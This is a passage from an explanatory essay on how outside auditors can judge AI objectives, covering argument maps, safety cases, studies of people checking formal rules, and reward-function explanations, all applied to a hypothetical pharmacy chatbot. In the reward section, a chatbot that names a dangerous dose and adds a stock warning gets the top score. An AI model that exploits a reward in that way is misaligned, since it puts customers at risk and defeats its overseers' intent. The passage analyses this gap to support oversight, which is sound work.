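Cullen and Sharma think prose is so demanding that people judge their own simplified summary of it, coloured by their existing views. A map takes less effort, so people can judge the argument itself. If so, maps could make outside audits fairer. An auditor who distrusts AI companies might consider a good reason fairly, and one who admires them might be less generous to a bad reason. There is a hint of this in the experiment, where supporters of the wall who had done badly on puzzles with tempting wrong answers seemed especially biased when they read the prose.

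But a larger change of opinion doesn't show better understanding. Participants took a comprehension quiz, but Cullen and Sharma don't report any scores. Nor did they ask anyone to name the argument's weakest step. Someone who fully understands a bad argument should find it less convincing, as an auditor would on realising that the pharmacy's chatbot can misquote a leaflet. So it is a good sign that people moved towards the author's conclusion only if the argument is sound, and people disagree about whether this one is.

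The jumbled map does not settle the matter either, because it shows only that not every diagram persuades, and no company would publish a jumble. The danger for an auditor is a well-drawn map of a flawed argument, with clear links but a missing objection. To find out whether maps help there, researchers would have to show people sound and flawed arguments in both formats. Maps that improve understanding should raise ratings of the sound arguments and lower ratings of the flawed ones, while maps that merely persuade should raise both. The same question arises for graphs of an AI's own reasoning, which can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

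The two experiments had different results, which may be because of who filled in the boxes. People who had to complete a blank template became more critical of one flawed article, and anyone filling in a box labelled "rebuttal" at least has to look for an objection. People who received an advocate's finished map thought better of the argument. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, and Cullen and Sharma's was a pilot that they planned to repeat with other arguments. Still, an outsider who wants to test a developer's reasons would probably do better to draw their own map than to study the developer's.

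### Drawing the objections

An auditor who draws the map has to work out which objections succeed. Suppose the pharmacy's argument for R2 meets an objection, and the objection meets a reply:

- A: Leaflets are accurate, so a reply that cites one is safe.
- B: The leaflets on the chain's website are years out of date, so citing them is not safe.
- C: The chain replaced all of those leaflets last month.

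C defeats B, which leaves no objection to A. Researchers in formal argumentation, a branch of AI and logic, draw this as the graph C → B → A, where each arrow is an attack. They have several competing theories about which arguments in such a graph a reasonable person should accept.

*Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) compared these theories with the judgement of 130 students from all faculties of the University of Luxembourg. Each student read three to five conflicting arguments, drew an arrow wherever one argument attacked another, discussed the drawing in a small group and then drew a final version. The students then decided whether to accept each argument, reject it or leave it undecided, first alone, then in the group and finally alone again.

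On their own, the students drew 64% of the arrows that the theory called for. After the discussion they drew 80%. The false alarm rate, the share of arrows they drew where none belonged, stayed at about one in five. A developer would want a panel of outsiders to improve in this way. But the study had no group that spent the extra time thinking alone, so some of the gain may have come from a second attempt.

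After discussing three arguments arranged like those about the leaflets, most students accepted A and C and rejected B, as they should under every theory. Before the discussion, their verdicts on A were not clearly different from guessing.

A harder set concerned whether amylase, a substance in saliva, is an enzyme. An encyclopaedia says it is, and a later article denies this. Two later studies correct the article but contradict each other about whether the enzyme is active. Under the most cautious theory, one accepts an argument only if nothing attacks it or if arguments already accepted defeat every attack on it. Since the two latest studies attack each other, that theory leaves everything undecided. Most students more sensibly left only the two studies undecided. They rejected the article, which is wrong whichever study is right, and accepted the encyclopaedia.

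These students had no special training, so the results are encouraging for non-experts. But every student drew arrows, so the experiment can't show that drawing them improved judgement. Guillaume and colleagues also told the students to ignore what they knew and go only by the text. An auditor can't do that, because the verdict on R2 depends on whether the chain actually replaced its leaflets.

### Safety cases

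Engineers in some industries have to put reasoning like this in a written safety case, which consists of a system's safety requirements, the evidence that the system meets them, and an argument that links the two. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) traces the practice to Britain between the 1950s and the 1980s, where it developed in response to accidents, including a fire at a nuclear reactor. Standards for railways and cars now require safety cases, and AI developers, including OpenAI, have begun to write them too. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, lists members of the public among the people who may need to read a safety case. It adds that there is no agreed correct format.

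The best-known format is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for which the same group maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A *goal* is a claim that the argument has to establish. A *strategy* explains how the writer has split a goal into smaller ones, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. Writers can also attach context, assumptions and justifications. A fragment for the pharmacy might look like this, although a real diagram would give each kind of element its own shape:

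```
GOAL 1: The assistant's advice about doses is safe
|       (CONTEXT: "safe" = no dose above the leaflet's limit)
|
STRATEGY: Deal with each way the advice could go wrong
|
+-- GOAL 2: It refers customers who ask about a
|           prescription dose to a pharmacist
|           SOLUTION: results of 1,000 test conversations
|
+-- GOAL 3: It quotes the leaflet correctly
            SOLUTION: a pharmacist's check of 200 replies
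```

A reader can see at a glance that both lower goals have evidence under them. But the right dose may depend on a customer's other medicines, and no branch covers that. The diagram makes it easy to spot a goal without evidence, but is much less helpful for noticing that a branch is missing.

Advocates of such diagrams say they make safety cases clearer. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) describes the diagrams as a "visual index" to the reasoning and evidence. *Combining software evidence* (2005) reports that a growing number of European aerospace, railway and defence companies had adopted GSN. Adoption shows that engineers find GSN useful, possibly for writing and updating their arguments, but it doesn't show that GSN helps reviewers judge those arguments.

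Holloway (2008), an engineer at NASA, accepted the advocates' claims in *Safety Case Notations* for people who like pictures but doubted them for people who, like him, prefer words. He rewrote a small GSN diagram about a control system in five ways: ordinary prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", an indented outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested brackets like those in a programming language. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers argue for a living and hardly ever use diagrams.

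Holloway's prose version contains the kind of error reviewers need to catch. The argument should establish that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. At one point the text reads "identified or sufficiently mitigated" instead, which would make the claim true of any identified hazard, however dangerous. The error is easy to miss in a paragraph. It might be easier to spot in the outline, where each claim has its own line, but Holloway did not test the formats on readers. He thought that a proper experiment would be very difficult and that nobody appeared to have done one. Researchers would have to decide, for example, whether it is worse for a sound argument to fail to convince readers or for an unsound one to convince them. In an audit of an AI objective, it is surely worse for an unsound argument to convince them.

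Nine years later, Heavner and Holloway proposed two more layouts, a structured document and a table, again without testing which works better. They advise writers to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make assessors more confident in an argument than they should be. But repeating information in the security risk tables helped people look things up, so a table that repeats a reassuring assumption in every row could be both easier to read and more misleading.

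### Faults that a diagram doesn't show

Some computer scientists want to write safety arguments in symbols that a computer can check. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reviewed 20 papers that proposed this and found that none gave substantial evidence of a benefit. It also explained that the benefit might be small because a computer can check that a conclusion follows from the premises, but not what the words mean. Given that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a computer will conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

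Real safety arguments seem to suffer mostly from faults of this second kind. Graydon cites a review by Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 faults in three safety arguments. In 16 cases the reasons given were not appropriate to the claim, and in 10 the language was ambiguous. Other faults included leaving out key evidence and generalising too hastily. None of the 45 was strictly a matter of logical form. Two people reviewed the arguments, and each missed some faults that the other caught.

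This matters for diagrams as well, because a diagram mainly adds form to a text. It shows that evidence is connected to a goal, but the reader still has to decide whether the evidence is any good. In the pharmacy's fragment, Goal 2 rests on 1,000 test conversations. The line between the two boxes looks the same whoever wrote those conversations, but if the chain's own staff wrote all of them in careful English, they are weak evidence about worried customers who type in a hurry.

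A tree can also hide the fact that several branches depend on the same thing. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of a test instrument that turns out to be faulty after engineers have used it throughout a project. They work with safety cases in which each piece of evidence has a confidence level. One formula for combining independent evidence for the same claim is:

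$$P = 1 - (1 - k)\prod_i (1 - v_i x_i)$$

Here *x* is the confidence that a piece of evidence is correct, *v* is how strongly it would support the claim, and *k* is the confidence in the claim without any evidence. Suppose the pharmacy has two tests, each with *x* = 0.8 and *v* = 1, and *k* = 0. Then *P* = 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96. But if one AI grader marked both tests, and the main worry is that the grader is unreliable, the tests will be wrong together. The confidence should then be close to 0.8, as if there had been only one test.

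Hobbs and colleagues looked for such weak points by labelling each piece of evidence in a sample safety case for a train with details such as who had produced and approved it, then searching the labels with a program. Casting doubt on one reviewer's approvals cut the confidence in the top claim by 68%, because that reviewer had approved almost all the test reports. A reader could not have seen this from the shape of the tree, which had 105 boxes. The pharmacy's auditor could get much of this benefit from a plain list of who, or which model, had checked each piece of evidence.

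Developers may also have an AI draft the safety case. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared 217 cases written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with seven written by people. The AI's links matched the human ones poorly, scoring 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in the other on the F-measure, which combines precision and completeness. They conclude that the AI captured the content of the human cases more reliably than their structure, but the part about content is doubtful because they paired each human box with an AI box even when the two had little in common. A link that differs from a human's also isn't necessarily wrong. No human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show whether a reader would notice a bad link in a tidy diagram.

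### Arguing that the system is unsafe

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which is an example of confirmation bias. In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an interview with Embedded, the safety engineer Chris Hobbs describes a game that demonstrates this bias. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and try to work out the rule by proposing more numbers. They try 12, 14 and 16, learn that these fit, and announce that the rule is even numbers. The actual rule is that each number must be larger than the last, but few players think of trying a number that would prove them wrong.

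GSN might encourage this habit, because the writer starts from the claim that the system is safe and works down to the evidence. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) later summarizes the result as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. The finding is about people who write safety cases, and readers may react differently, although an auditor can only read what the writer included.

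Hobbs's employer, BlackBerry QNX, makes an operating system used in cars and trains. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six safety cases for it, and auditors accepted them all. For the 2018 version, engineers kept GSN but turned the task round. They had to record every reason to think the system *unsafe* and then try to eliminate each one. Their doubts were of three kinds, which also fit the pharmacy's second goal:

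- The claim is wrong: the assistant sometimes gives a prescription dose without mentioning a pharmacist.
- The evidence is wrong: somebody marked the test conversations carelessly.
- The evidence is right but doesn't support the claim: the tests covered only common medicines.

The 2018 exercise found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed. One involved a rule that programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check with every code change they submitted. When engineers asked whether people followed this rule, the answer had always been yes. But when they asked if anyone could recall a time it wasn't followed, some programmers said people did not always publish the results again after revising code in response to a review. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to say so.

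This is one company's experience, told by someone who believes in the method, and the engineers may simply have tried harder in 2018. Hobbs grants that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes. Even so, the company kept the same notation, GSN, and changed the question that people had to answer. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) likewise argues that substantial improvement doesn't require new notations or tools.

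An outsider can ask for counterexamples without drawing anything. If the auditor asks the pharmacy's staff for a conversation in which the assistant gave a dose without referring the customer to a pharmacist, the staff have to look for one. If the auditor asks only whether the assistant refers customers to a pharmacist, they can honestly say yes, because it nearly always does.

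## Checking whether a set of rules allows harmful behaviour

If the pharmacy's staff can't think of a conversation that went wrong, the auditor has to find a counterexample by looking for behaviour that obeys every rule and still hurts a customer.

Good and bad examples carry very different weight in this search. A reply that follows the rules and helps the customer shows almost nothing, because the rules allow countless other replies. A single reply that follows the rules and harms the customer settles the matter. If *A* is the set of behaviours that obey the rules and *G* is the set of behaviours that turn out well, the rules are sound when

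$$A \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad A \subseteq G$$

In words, it must be possible to obey the rules, and everything that obeys them must turn out well.

### Capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a set of rules allows harmful behaviour. They recruited 62 adults, partly from a volunteer pool that includes the general public and partly by emailing research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical logic to describe and check systems. They counted 13 participants as familiar with formal methods, after lowering some people's ratings of their own familiarity because a few thought everyday arithmetic was formal logic.

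Participants saw a map of a grid on which a blue robot had to reach a flag, carry it home and avoid any red players, who never moved. They also saw a set of rules for the robot and had to say whether the rules guaranteed a win, were impossible to obey, or allowed the robot to lose. Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60, after practice questions with feedback, and earned 67 cents per correct answer on top of a $5 fee.

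The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic (the STL of the title), a formal language for saying when things must happen. Its main operators are *G*, for something that must hold throughout a period, and *F*, for something that must happen at least once in it. Here is an invented rule for a map without red players:

$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \land F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home})$$

This means that at some point between steps 0 and 20 the robot is at the flag, and at some point between steps 0 and 20 it is at home. A robot that fetches the flag and brings it back obeys the rule, so the rule looks fine. But the robot starts at home, so it has met the condition about home before it moves. It can walk to the flag, stay there for the rest of the game and lose without breaking the rule. A sound version has to put the two events in order:

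$$F_{[0,10]}\big(\text{at flag} \land F_{[0,10]}(\text{at home})\big)$$

Now the robot has to reach the flag within ten steps and be home within ten steps of being there.

Participants saw some rule sets as formulas like these, some as English text with each condition on its own indented line, and some as decision trees. They gave the right answer 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

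Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. A person who realised that a rule set was faulty but chose the wrong kind of fault got no credit, so 45% somewhat understates how often people noticed a problem. But the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph (MIT News, 2023), and most real objectives are much longer.

The format made no significant difference. If the three formats appeared about equally often, people made roughly 600 judgements with each, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the 28 points that Bauer and Johnson-Laird found for their jigsaw-like diagrams, but it could have missed a small one. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and they disagreed most about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

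Those jigsaw-like diagrams worked because they showed the possibilities. A decision tree of the robot's rules shows the conditions, but the reader still has to imagine the paths that satisfy them. This may be why the tree didn't help, although Siu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Affirmation bias

The average combines very different results for sound and faulty rule sets. Participants were right more often than wrong when a rule set was sound (*d* = 0.82), but wrong more often than right, and by a wider margin, when it allowed the robot to lose (*d* = 1.12). Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a rule set sound whether or not it is.

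Auditors with this bias raise few false alarms but have a low hit rate. That combination is bad for an outside audit, which would mostly produce approvals that the developer could quote.

Siu and colleagues suspect that people stop looking once they find one winning plan. In the invented rule above, the first plan that comes to mind is to fetch the flag and bring it home, and that plan wins. They also cite older psychology research that found people take longer to process negative information and avoid the effort when they can.

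People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.28), but those who knew the methods well were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. Everyone else was a little more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful (*d* = 0.12). A developer therefore couldn't identify the reliable verdicts by asking auditors how sure they were. Experts in formal methods rarely check rules by hand in their work, though. Siu and colleagues think that experience of auditing or quality assurance might be more useful, since those jobs involve looking for ways in which rules fail.

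Siu and colleagues found 25 papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such rules were easy for people to interpret. Three cited some social science in support, but none had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the rules. "Researchers confuse the fact that formal specifications have precise semantics with them being interpretable", Siu told MIT News. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) indicates that such tests are also rare across explainable AI research. That paper adds that specialists can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand a method they helped to design, so a developer's own staff are poor judges of whether outsiders can use its rules.

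### Making people show their work

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them keep looking might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 adults in a follow-up, also titled *STL*. They used a simpler game, in which the robot won if it reached a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

The researchers divided participants into three groups. A control group only read the rules before answering. The other two groups also had to draw paths for the robot, a kind of exercise educators call active learning. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

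| Group | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although people who drew paths took about twice as long. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement, so it doesn't show that drawing paths is useless. An improvement of that size would still leave auditors wrong about a quarter of the time.

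The paths help to explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, about a third of them broke the rules, even though the researchers had asked only for paths that obeyed them, so some people were evidently misreading the rules. But when a rule set was faulty, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the rules well enough to produce good examples but were misled by them. The design encouraged this to some extent, because answering "valid" required three winning paths. An auditor who approves a chatbot after liking its replies to a few ordinary questions is making the same mistake.

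One participant did search for failures: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Switching to this kind of search also helped BlackBerry QNX's engineers find problems in their safety case. Hurley and colleagues recommend testing whether people do better after training in finding failures, and whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, who look for failures at work, would do better than experts in logic.

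The higher accuracy in 2024 might suggest that people find such rules easier to check than the first experiment implied. The two experiments differ in too many ways to support that:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per rule set | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Format | formula, indented English or tree | formula with words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY |
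| Accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Offering two answers instead of three made correct guesses more likely and meant participants did not have to say what kind of fault a rule set had. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, some of whom had spent less than a minute on each question. However, their rule sets were longer.

The affirmation bias did not reappear in 2024. Accuracy did not differ significantly between sound and unsound rule sets. Perhaps having to produce a losing path made some people look for one, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the participants drew no paths. The evidence for the bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for low accuracy, which both experiments found. In both, people's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right.

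### What "until" means

Some failures start with misreading a single word. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, which is related to the language in the robot experiments but describes the order of events without clock times. They began after watching a roboticist make a mistake while explaining the logic to a research audience. Neither the roboticist nor the audience noticed it.

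Over two years, the study tested students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. When translating short formulas into English, students got 23% or 24% wrong, depending on the year, and researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups did worse when writing formulas from English sentences, with students getting 47% wrong and researchers 28%.

The operator "until" caused much of the trouble. In the logic, "*x* until *y*" means that *y* eventually happens and that *x* holds up to that moment. Many people thought the formula would also be true if *y* never happened and *x* went on forever. Nine of the 11 students in the last round made this mistake. Others thought *x* had to stop when *y* began, which the logic doesn't require.

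Everyday English encourages both mistakes. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. Most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival, but would not be surprised if the charged robot stayed in its dock for a while. Both descriptions use "until", and people infer what happens next from what they know about batteries and motors.

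Another common error was leaving out "always", so a rule meant to apply throughout a conversation might apply only at the start. People also read an "always" into rules that didn't contain one, which could make a weak rule look stronger than it is.

Experts make these mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested attendees of a specialist symposium on a version of the logic for sequences that end. These experts got 34% of their formulas and 20% of their English descriptions wrong. The test was harder than what most auditors would face, because it covered subtle differences between two versions of the logic. Researchers have since built software tutors that drill learners on their particular misconceptions, including the one in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman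 and colleagues, 2025), but a parent or patient is unlikely to take a course before reading a chatbot's rules.

Misreading probably explains only part of the low accuracy in the robot experiments. People who read short formulas one at a time got most of them right, but people who had to consider every path a set of rules allowed did much worse. This comparison is rough because the populations differed, but the English format in the 2023 experiment, which had no symbols to misread, didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

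### How far the robot results carry over

Siu and colleagues had people check rules about squares in a grid, which are unlike anything used to train a chatbot, and they decline to predict from their results how well people would check a real robot. The task was new to all participants. Only a few dollars were at stake, while a real auditor who missed a fault might lose their job or allow someone to get hurt. Participants also did not know how often the rules were likely to be faulty, whereas an auditor might know the developer's record.

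A stronger objection is that chatbot objectives are written in ordinary language and concern ordinary life. A pharmacist who reads R3 knows which doses are dangerous and has met the customers who ask about them. Such knowledge helps an auditor decide where to look for harm, but nothing comparable could help in the grid game. So the experiments may well underestimate what an auditor with relevant experience could find.

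But ordinary language has risks too. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter in which even computer scientists trained in formal specification fell back on the habits of everyday conversation when rules referred to familiar things, so Hurley and colleagues chose not to give participants a full English translation. Ordinary language is also vaguer. The robot's rules had one correct reading, which a computer could check, while "answers the question asked" can mean different things to the auditor and the AI grader. The robot's rules also specified only what was allowed, so participants never had to compare scores.

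People do have trouble with plain English rules, as an experiment on smart homes shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, give the example of Alice, who wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep and whenever it is night. Her home has three rules:

1. Lock the door when Alice falls asleep.
2. Lock it when night begins.
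3. Lock it again if someone unlocks it at night *and* Alice is asleep.

The rules miss two cases, although each rule sounds sensible and together they appear to cover everything. The door stays unlocked if someone unlocks it at night while Alice is awake, or during the day while she is asleep. To cover both cases, Alice needs to replace the last rule with two, one for whenever she is asleep and one for whenever it is night.

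### Showing outcomes instead of rules

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between several specifications, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them, and showing them examples of what the rules allow. The smart-home experiment had already used both methods.

In an online study, Zhao and colleagues gave 107 people six tasks, most of which involved choosing the set of smart-home rules that met a goal. Each person used one of five displays. The first showed the rules themselves, one set at a time, and the second showed them side by side with the differences highlighted. The third used flowcharts of situations in which the sets led to different results, such as the door being locked under one set and unlocked under the other. The fourth asked people which result they wanted in each situation, and the fifth listed what would always or never happen.

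On tasks with short, simple rules, people did well enough with the rules alone. On the three tasks with long, overlapping rules, people did significantly better with at least one of the displays about outcomes than with either display of the rules, and took about the same time. The flowcharts had this advantage on two of the three tasks. On a task with 27 sets to choose from, none of the new displays had a significant advantage over the rules.

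These flowcharts are diagrams that helped, unlike the decision trees in the robot experiment. They showed what would happen, and a program had already found the situations that mattered, a task Larkin and Simon call search. The participants were not fully representative of the public, as 56% had some technical background. Their confidence didn't vary significantly between displays, so people who got more answers right did not feel surer of them.

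A more recent tool, Pick, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, applies the idea to rules written by AI. An AI model proposes several possible formal rules for a user's request in English. Pick then looks for a concrete case that one candidate allows and another forbids, and asks the user whether the case is acceptable. The answers eliminate candidates until one is left. If none survives, Pick reports that no candidate matched what the user wanted. In the researchers' experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidate rules. The researchers had expected that asking people to approve a rule would lead to "meaningless confirmation", as happens with security and medical alerts.

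Pick also worked with people who had essentially no knowledge of temporal logic. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues asked them only to accept or reject example sequences. Participants needed a median of 8 judgements when there were three candidate rules, and 13 when there were nine. That is a modest amount of work for one rule, but an objective with hundreds of rules would need far more.

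An auditor usually starts with one published set of rules and has no alternatives to compare it with. But developers revise their specifications, and outsiders could learn more from a display of the conversations that each revision would change than from a list of edited sentences. The method shows only cases where the versions would produce different behaviour, so it would miss any fault that the old and new versions share.

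In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) warn that people often make errors when they label examples one by one, and propose letting them choose between a few behaviours instead. The evidence so far favours showing people consequences, but less is known about how best to collect their judgements.

### The gap in R5

Under the pharmacy's R5, if the user says it is an emergency, the grader should score only whether the reply gives the emergency number. Suppose a customer writes that they have taken three times the daily limit of paracetamol and still have a headache, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen too. The customer needs urgent medical help but hasn't said it is an emergency, and may not know that it is.

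Read literally, R5 doesn't apply. A reply that says the two medicines can be taken together and cites the leaflet earns 3 points under R1 and R2, and loses none under R3 because nobody has mentioned a prescription dose. The reply obeys every rule, but the customer goes without treatment. A generous AI grader might decide that describing an overdose counts as saying it is an emergency, but R5 doesn't require this.

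The decision tree has the same gap. Its first question is "Does the user say it is an emergency?", and the answer for this customer is no, so the tree leads to the box with the ordinary points. The tree shows the rules accurately and its two branches cover every customer, but the first question sends this customer down the wrong branch. Putting that question at the top might lead some readers to wonder about people who don't use the word "emergency", but it might equally reassure them that the rules have dealt with emergencies.

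An auditor who checks R5 by imagining a customer who writes "this is an emergency" will see the chatbot give the number and move on, like the participants who found one winning path. Asking how a customer could come to harm while the chatbot obeys every rule is more likely to expose the gap. The auditor could also compare R5 with an alternative that applies when the user *describes* something that needs urgent help:

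| Customer's message | R5 as written | Alternative R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has taken three times the daily limit of paracetamol and asks about ibuprofen | Ordinary points | Only the emergency number counts |
| Says it's an emergency because they fly tomorrow, and asks whether the shop opens on Sunday | Only the emergency number counts | Ordinary points |

The second message shows another fault, which is that R5, as written, gives no credit for telling a hurried traveller the opening hours. A parent with no training in logic could look at either row and say which result is right.

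Somebody still has to think of the messages. Pick can compute cases that two formal rules treat differently, but no program can do this reliably for rules written in ordinary English. An AI model could suggest some messages but might miss the one that matters. Pharmacists and people who answer poison helplines know how callers describe an overdose, and they could probably supply that message without seeing a diagram.

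## Working out which behaviour a reward function favours

An objective can reward a harmful reply, not just allow one as R5 does. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much of a prescription medicine to take. The chatbot could name a dangerously high dose and add a stock line about asking a pharmacist. That reply could please the customer, who wanted a number. The table compares it with three others. All four cite the leaflet.

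| Reply | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose with a stock warning; customer pleased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Correct dose with the same warning; customer pleased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Dangerous dose with no warning; customer pleased | 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| No dose, only a referral to a pharmacist; customer not pleased | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The dangerous reply with a warning earns 4 points, the most the rules allow, and the cautious reply earns 1. R3 deducts points for a missing warning, not for a wrong dose, so adding one stock sentence avoids the whole penalty. Even without that sentence, the dangerous reply ties with the cautious one. The correct dose earns as much as the dangerous dose, so training on these rules wouldn't push the chatbot towards the correct one. An auditor could easily miss this and conclude that the objective puts safety first,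 because R3 has the biggest number.

Each rule is easy to understand on its own, but adding them up is harder, and the decision tree leaves that to the reader. A bigger tree could give the total for every combination of the ordinary rules, but it still wouldn't show that a dangerous reply can earn the top score, because no branch depends on whether the dose is right. Totals for sample replies would show this, but only if the sample included a dangerous reply.

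### Ways to present a reward function

A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, such as the pharmacy's rules with their points. Most research on how well people understand reward functions comes from robotics and games. One reason for this research, according to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), is that people can teach a robot more efficiently when they can see what it has got wrong about their goals. An auditor looks for similar mistakes but can only report them.

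The most direct way to present a reward function is to show its formula. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) uses a weighted sum, like the one for rubric scores. Each feature of a situation, such as whether a reply cites the leaflet, earns a number of points called its weight, and the formula adds these up.

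The formula is complete, but the biggest weight doesn't always have the biggest effect on behaviour. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error) to play Pac-Man. One agent got 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many. Someone who had seen only the point values would probably have expected it to chase ghosts.

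Weights can also mislead readers about what the developer considers important. Booth (2024) found in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* that experts write reward functions to suit the learning algorithm, not as statements independent of it. For example, an engineer at the pharmacy might have kept R3 at −3 only because a larger penalty made the chatbot refuse too many questions during training.

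Reward decomposition splits the score into parts and draws each part as a bar. In games, the bars usually show predictions. An agent estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward it will get if it takes action *a* in situation *s*, and the total is the sum of a separate estimate for each type of reward *c*:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

A driving agent might have one bar for speed and another for changing lanes. Comparing the bars for two actions shows which reward led the agent to choose one over the other. The pharmacy's chatbot is scored after a single reply, so there are no future rewards to predict, and the rows of the table above already give as numbers what reward bars would show.

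An abstraction simplifies the reward function by grouping features. The pharmacy could tell auditors that R1 and R4 reward usefulness and that R2 and R3 reward caution. This summary is quick to read, but it hides that R3 concerns the warning and not the dose.

Researchers can also show auditors an agent's behaviour instead of its rewards, for example in clips of moments when its choice mattered a great deal. The auditors then have to infer what the rewards favour from what the agent did.

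### What counts as understanding

Researchers test whether these methods work by asking people to rank the features by importance, predict the agent's next action, or pick the behaviour that would score best. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, analysed several such measures and found two components: knowing the features and their weights, and knowing the behaviour that results.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah measured both. For the features, they turned a person's ranking into a set of paired comparisons, *H*, and compared it with the true set, *T*:

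$$\text{feature ranking} = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}$$

The true order of three of the pharmacy's rules by size of weight is R3, R1, R2. Someone who answers R1, R3, R2 gets two of the three pairwise comparisons right. The true order and this answer contain four different comparisons between them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

For behaviour, they asked people to show the best way of doing the task and measured how far it fell short:

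$$\text{best demonstration} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The pharmacy's best ordinary total is 4. Its worst is −3, for a reply that only gives the dose of some other prescription medicine, without a referral. An auditor may rank all the rules perfectly and still expect the cautious reply to score best. That reply is worth 1, which is 3 below the best total on a range of 7, so the auditor gets 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

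Auditors need to work out which behaviour a reward function favours. A study in which people only rank features can therefore make a format look more useful than it would be in an audit.

### Detail and effort

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations of reward functions with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people understood the function less well and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with more effort. Abstractions were the next most effective approach and, for complex functions, were also associated with less effort and better ratings.

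This is fairly encouraging for written rules, since a list of rules and points is direct information, but less so for long objectives, because a developer will be tempted to publish a summary.

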